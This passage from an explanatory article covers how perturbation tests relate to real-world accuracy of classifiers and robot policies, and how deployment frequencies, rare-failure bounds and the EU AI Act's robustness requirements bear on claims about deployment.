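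The drawer task was the easiest in simulation but by far the hardest in reality. Yin and colleagues attribute its difficulty to small control errors, which matter more when the robot has to flip the drawer over. The higher physical scores on the other two tasks may partly reflect the scoring rule. A physical attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot had time to retry. These figures compare different tasks, so they do not contradict the claim that noise helps rank policies on a single task.

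Ordinary validation may not be enough to choose between training seeds. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four versions of SmolVLA, a small robot policy, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. On the physical arm, the four versions began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 attempts. These differences were larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.04), but the versions' errors in predicting actions from unseen demonstrations differed by only about 1%. A stress test might have distinguished the versions, but the study does not test whether action noise would have.

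### Three forms of prediction

A study's claim that synthetic results predict real ones may mean that the synthetic results rank models correctly, predict their accuracy under the real shift, or identify the inputs the models will get wrong. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Rank agreement measures only whether two tests put the models in the same order. Suppose three classifiers score 90%, 80% and 70% on corrupted images, and 60%, 50% and 40% in real fog. The rank correlation and the Pearson correlation are both perfect, because every score falls by the same 30 points. The corrupted-image scores would therefore correctly identify the best classifier in fog but overestimate its accuracy by 30 points. *MANIGUARD* explicitly makes this distinction for its simulator, whose results show which policy is safer but not how unsafe a policy is.

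In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, replacing a simulated banana with corn, a carrot and three other objects changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking.

Rank agreement also depends on which models are compared. It is easy to rank a 2015 network below a 2023 one, so a set with many such pairs will produce a high correlation. A developer usually has to choose between two recent models with similar scores, and small errors in the test can reverse their order. The study of the three simulators therefore also reports a measure that penalises a wrong order more heavily when the real gap between two policies is large.

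Predictions of a model's absolute accuracy are naturally judged by their average error in percentage points. Wei and colleagues report average errors of 2.69 points for screens and 3.03 for prints, but their statistical model was first fitted to real results to learn how scores on corrupted inputs translate into scores on recaptured ones. Without some real data, an evaluator cannot know whether severity 3 is milder or harsher than the conditions the model will encounter.

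A perturbation test may predict a classifier's accuracy under a real shift exactly without predicting which inputs it will get wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 images wrong under synthetic blur and 20 of the same 100 images wrong with a real blurred lens. If four images are in both groups, that is the overlap expected by chance, and an evaluator who used the synthetic blur test to choose which images to check would do no better than by choosing at random.

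A perturbation test can help find failures even if its strength is wrong. Synthetic blur that is far too mild will underestimate the number of real failures, but the images that come closest to failing under it may still be the ones that fail under the real lens. To use the test this way, the evaluator has to keep the result for every image. In the work of Wei and colleagues, these individual results clearly improved the choice of images to photograph. Summaries of how each classifier's answers changed from clean to corrupted images were less consistently useful for predicting its overall accuracy. Adding these summaries to a fuller set of synthetic results reduced the prediction error for prints from 3.35 to 2.25 points but raised it for screens from 2.88 to 3.00.

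## From test results to a claim about deployment

A perturbation test measures a model's accuracy under conditions the evaluator chose. Someone deciding whether to use the model wants to know its accuracy on the inputs it will receive in deployment. To estimate this from the test results, the evaluator also needs to know how often each condition occurs, how severe it usually is, which conditions occur together, and what share of inputs is of a kind nobody tested.

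### Weighting the results

Suppose a harbour uses a classifier to identify types of boat from camera images. Its accuracy is 95% on clean images, 80% on blurred ones and 60% in fog. The harbour's records show that 90% of images are clean, 8% are blurred and 2% are foggy. Expected accuracy is the average of the three scores, weighted by these shares:

0.90 × 95% + 0.08 × 80% + 0.02 × 60% = 93.1%

The plain average of the three scores, 78.3%, would be right only for a harbour where each condition occurred a third of the time.

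Now suppose that 5% of all images are of a kind the evaluator never tested, such as night scenes, and that the other 95% have the same mix as before. If A is the expected accuracy on the tested kinds and u is the untested share, then

(1 − u)A ≤ overall accuracy ≤ (1 − u)A + u

The lower limit, 88.4%, assumes that the classifier gets every night image wrong, and the upper limit, 93.4%, assumes that it gets every one right. The range is five points wide because 5% of the images are untested, so testing more clean, blurred or foggy images would not narrow it. The evaluator could narrow the range to between 90.4% and 93.2% by assuming that accuracy at night is between 40% and 95%, but the narrower range is only as reliable as that assumption.

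Expected accuracy also changes with the weather. In the table, foggy images replace clean ones, and the share of blurred images stays at 8%. The last column again assumes that 5% of all images are untested and that the shares apply to the other 95%.

| Foggy images (%) | Clean images (%) | Expected accuracy (%) | Range with 5% untested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 93.1 | 88.4 to 93.4 |
| 10 | 82 | 90.3 | 85.8 to 90.8 |
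| 20 | 72 | 86.8 | 82.5 to 87.5 |
| 50 | 42 | 76.3 | 72.5 to 77.5 |

Accuracy drops by 0.35 points for each percentage point of images that are foggy instead of clean, so it falls below 90% once about 11% of images are foggy. A yearly average can hide months when this happens. If nearly all of the harbour's fog comes in November, fog could make up 20% of that month's images but only 2% of the year's.

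The shares are usually estimates too. If the harbour checked 500 randomly chosen images and found 10 foggy ones, the 95% interval for the share of fog would run from about 1% to 3.6%. The score in fog may also be wrong, because accuracy in artificial fog can be a poor estimate of accuracy in real fog. If accuracy in real fog were 40% instead of 60%, expected accuracy would fall by 0.4 points over the year but by 4 points in November.

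### Severity, combinations and the cost of errors

The 60% score in fog is an average over severities. Suppose the classifier scores 75% in light fog, 60% in medium fog and 45% in dense fog, and the test used each severity equally often. If 70% of the harbour's foggy images show light fog, 20% medium and 10% dense, accuracy in fog there is 69%. The equal weighting that suites such as ImageNet-C use would understate that accuracy by nine points.

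The calculation so far treats blur and fog as separate, but fog may cause blur by making the camera's autofocus fail. If each problem removed the same fraction of correct answers as it does alone, accuracy on images with both would be 0.80 × 0.60 / 0.95, or 51%. The robot policy in LIBERO-Plus did worse on pairs of changes than this rule predicts, so suppose the true figure is 40%. If half of the foggy images are also blurred, expected accuracy falls by only 0.2 points over the year, but by 2 points in November. An evaluator therefore needs records of which conditions occur together, as well as how often each occurs.

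Expected accuracy also counts every error equally, while some errors do much more harm than others. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. Parents would rather the filter block some harmless videos than show a harmful one. A shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves. The evaluator should choose a measure that reflects these differences in harm before weighting the results, because a perturbation could leave accuracy unchanged while replacing minor errors with harmful ones.

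### What failing and passing show

A single failure on a realistic input shows a weakness. If the classifier labels a ferry in ordinary fog as a cargo ship, that image disproves the claim that it always recognises ferries in fog. A thousand correct answers would not prove the claim, because the next ferry might look different. They would show only that the classifier handles the images the evaluator tried.

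A failure is good evidence of a weakness only if the input could plausibly occur, the stored label still applies, and the error is not chance variation that would also appear in a null run. Even then, it does not show how often such failures would happen in deployment. A classifier can tend to misclassify ferries seen through fog at sunset and still be good enough for a harbour where those conditions almost never occur.

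Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), makes a similar point about passed tests in a non-binding guide to robustness. Its example is a photograph of a car that a classifier should still recognise after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A guarantee for that photograph does not extend to others. AESIA recommends running such local checks as widely as possible. This makes the evaluator more likely to find weak spots, but the inputs between the tested ones remain untested. A mathematical proof can cover every input within a defined range, but AESIA notes that the range is hard to define when single features, such as the brightness of one pixel, have no meaning of their own.

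The guide also shows that even a simple test can need a lot of interpretation. In one example, a system classifies written complaints as true or false, and the evaluator randomly changes 5% of the words in each complaint to see whether its classification changes. Random edits can alter a complaint's meaning, so some of the changed classifications may be correct. AESIA considers it especially serious to label a true complaint as false, so the evaluator should count the two kinds of error separately. The example uses equal numbers of true and false complaints, so the evaluator would have to reweight the results to match the proportions in deployment.

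Because failures are more informative than passes, perturbation tests are a good low-effort way to search for problems that the evaluator can then check under real conditions. Wei and colleagues used them this way to choose which images to photograph again.

### Rare failures

A run without failures can still limit how common failures are. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

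p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. One failure in 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. When there are no failures in n trials, the limit is approximately 3/n, so an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that failures occur less than once in 10,000 inputs.

These limits can allow many failures in a busy system. If the harbour's cameras take 10,000 images a day, a failure rate of 1% means 100 failures a day.

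The trials also have to be independent random draws from the conditions the claim is about. Ten blurred copies of one photograph of a boat are not independent, because they all show the same boat from the same angle. A model will probably pass all ten if it recognises the boat easily, and may fail all ten if it has never seen that type of boat.

Suppose 5% of boats are of a type that the classifier always gets wrong, and it makes no other errors. A test on 300 randomly chosen photographs would almost certainly include at least one of these boats. A test on 30 photographs, with ten blurred copies of each, would include none of them 21% of the time, and the evaluator would then report 300 passes out of 300. Counting only the 30 photographs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, which allows for the true rate of 5%.

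Reusing a test after fixing the failures causes a similar problem. AESIA suggests a cycle in which the provider tests the system, analyses the results and, if robustness is insufficient, changes the system, the measures or the experiment until it reaches its goal. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but the final score should come from randomly chosen items that were not used in this cycle, as when picking the best of several training seeds.

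### What evidence typical claims need

A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the tested model and inputs. The table compares four common claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a perturbation test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| This model loses accuracy under this blur | Clean and blurred scores on the same items, an identical pipeline, a stated severity and an interval for the drop | Nearly all of the evidence |
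| Model A is more robust than model B | The same perturbations and random draws for both, a definition of "more robust", and an interval for the difference | Most of the evidence, for the perturbations tested |
| This training method gives robust models | Several training runs, a fair comparison method, and perturbations that differ from the training edits | The scores of each trained model |
| This system is safe to deploy | Data from the intended setting, the frequency of each condition, the cost of errors, and tests of human oversight and backup plans | A search for weaknesses and estimates for some conditions |

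Suppose model A is the harbour's classifier, and a rival, B, scores 94% on clean images, 80% in blur and 85% in fog. B is more robust to fog, but with fog in 2% of images, its expected accuracy is 92.7%, slightly below A's 93.1%. B becomes the better choice once fog makes up more than about 3.5% of images, and at 20% its expected accuracy is 91.1%, compared with 86.8% for A. The test results are therefore enough to show that B is more robust to this fog, but predicting whether B will be more accurate at this harbour also requires the weather records.

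Papers on training methods also often claim broad robustness after a narrow test. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* compares the scope of selected studies of agents. Each study tested changes in only some parts of the interaction between agent and environment, and none changed how the agent observes its surroundings or how the hardware and software carry out its policy. In the paper's own experiments, the ranking of the methods depended on which part changed. A paper that tests only changes in physics should therefore claim robustness to those changes, not to distribution shift in general.

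"Safe to deploy" is a claim about a whole system, which usually includes people and equipment as well as a model. A system whose classifier makes many mistakes in fog could be safe if a person checks every foggy image, while even an accurate classifier could be dangerous to use if nobody can correct its errors in time. The evaluator also has to test the system on the hardware it will run on, because a slower processor, for example, could delay a robot's commands even if the policy is unchanged.

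### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or that control the safety functions of certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings.

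Article 15 sets no minimum scores and specifies no tests. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this leaves providers with too little guidance, and that a useful requirement has to state which aspect of performance must stay stable, under which changes and in which setting. For example, a hospital might require a system that reads CT scans to stay accurate across scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and more specific ones for each field. Similarly, in the harbour example, no single accuracy threshold for "fog" would suit both a place that rarely has fog and one that has it every morning.

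| Requirement in Article 15 | What a perturbation test contributes | What else the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Declare accuracy and how it was measured | Separate scores for clean, blurred and foggy inputs | Representative data from the intended setting |
| Perform consistently over the lifecycle | A test that the provider can repeat after each update | Monitoring for new kinds of input and changed answers |
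| Be resilient to errors and faults | Results with noise, missing data or delayed commands | A study of which faults are likely and how much harm they do |
| Reduce harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Little, because the test uses a frozen model | Tests and monitoring of the system as it learns |
| Resist attacks | Little, because ordinary perturbations are not chosen to cause failure | Adversarial tests and security measures |

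These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

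Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A company could therefore keep selling an older system with the same frozen model to private customers without meeting the requirements, even if the conditions in which they use it have changed.

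The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for specifications on subjects including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards institute, lists the robustness standard as a project begun on 4 August 2026, two days after the original deadline. Its planned number is EN 18229-5. Older guidance, including AESIA's, refers to a draft numbered 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, but that number now belongs to a standard on transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

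Work on measuring accuracy is further along. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft standard for evaluating computer vision systems, went out for comment in March 2026. It describes accuracy scores as measurements made at one time under defined test conditions, and states that they do not by themselves guarantee stable performance everywhere. It also recommends test data that are statistically representative of real operating conditions. A suite with equal numbers of images at every severity would need reweighting to meet that recommendation.

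According to Tamponi and colleagues, an existing international report on neural networks gives a less helpful definition of robustness, as keeping the same level of performance under any circumstances. No finite test could show this, and no real system could achieve it, because some fog, for example, is too thick to see through. A provider needs a definition that specifies the circumstances.

### Setting limits on where a system operates

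A provider can also avoid some failures by restricting the conditions in which the system runs. The AI Act's introduction gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation outside predetermined boundaries. AESIA advises providers to build systems that can detect when they are running outside their intended conditions, alert a person and, if nobody responds in time, shut down.

Perturbation tests can help set these boundaries. The harbour might run its classifier on images with increasingly thick artificial fog, find the threshold where accuracy falls below an acceptable level, and confirm that threshold with real images. If the system sent every foggy image to a person, its accuracy on the rest would be 93.8% when 2% of images have fog and 93.5% in November, when 20% do. People would have to check a fifth of the images that month.

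The fog detector then needs its own test. If it missed half of the foggy images in November, accuracy on the images left to the classifier would be 89.8%. The harbour can also track the share of images the detector reports as foggy, which doesn't require knowing which boats the images show, and use it to update the expected accuracy each month.

Boundaries can also concern missing information. In another of AESIA's examples, a system that ranks employees for promotion flags anyone with less information on file than average, so that staff can complete the record. An evaluator could delete entries from complete records and check whether the flag appears and how far each person's rank moves. As with the hospital's blood-pressure readings, random deletions would not reproduce any pattern in whose entries are missing in real records.

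The European Union has removed machinery, including robots, from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A perturbation test could help a manufacturer set limits on lighting, camera position and object weight for a robot arm, but the manufacturer would still need physical trials near those limits, including trials of whether the arm stops safely when conditions go outside them.
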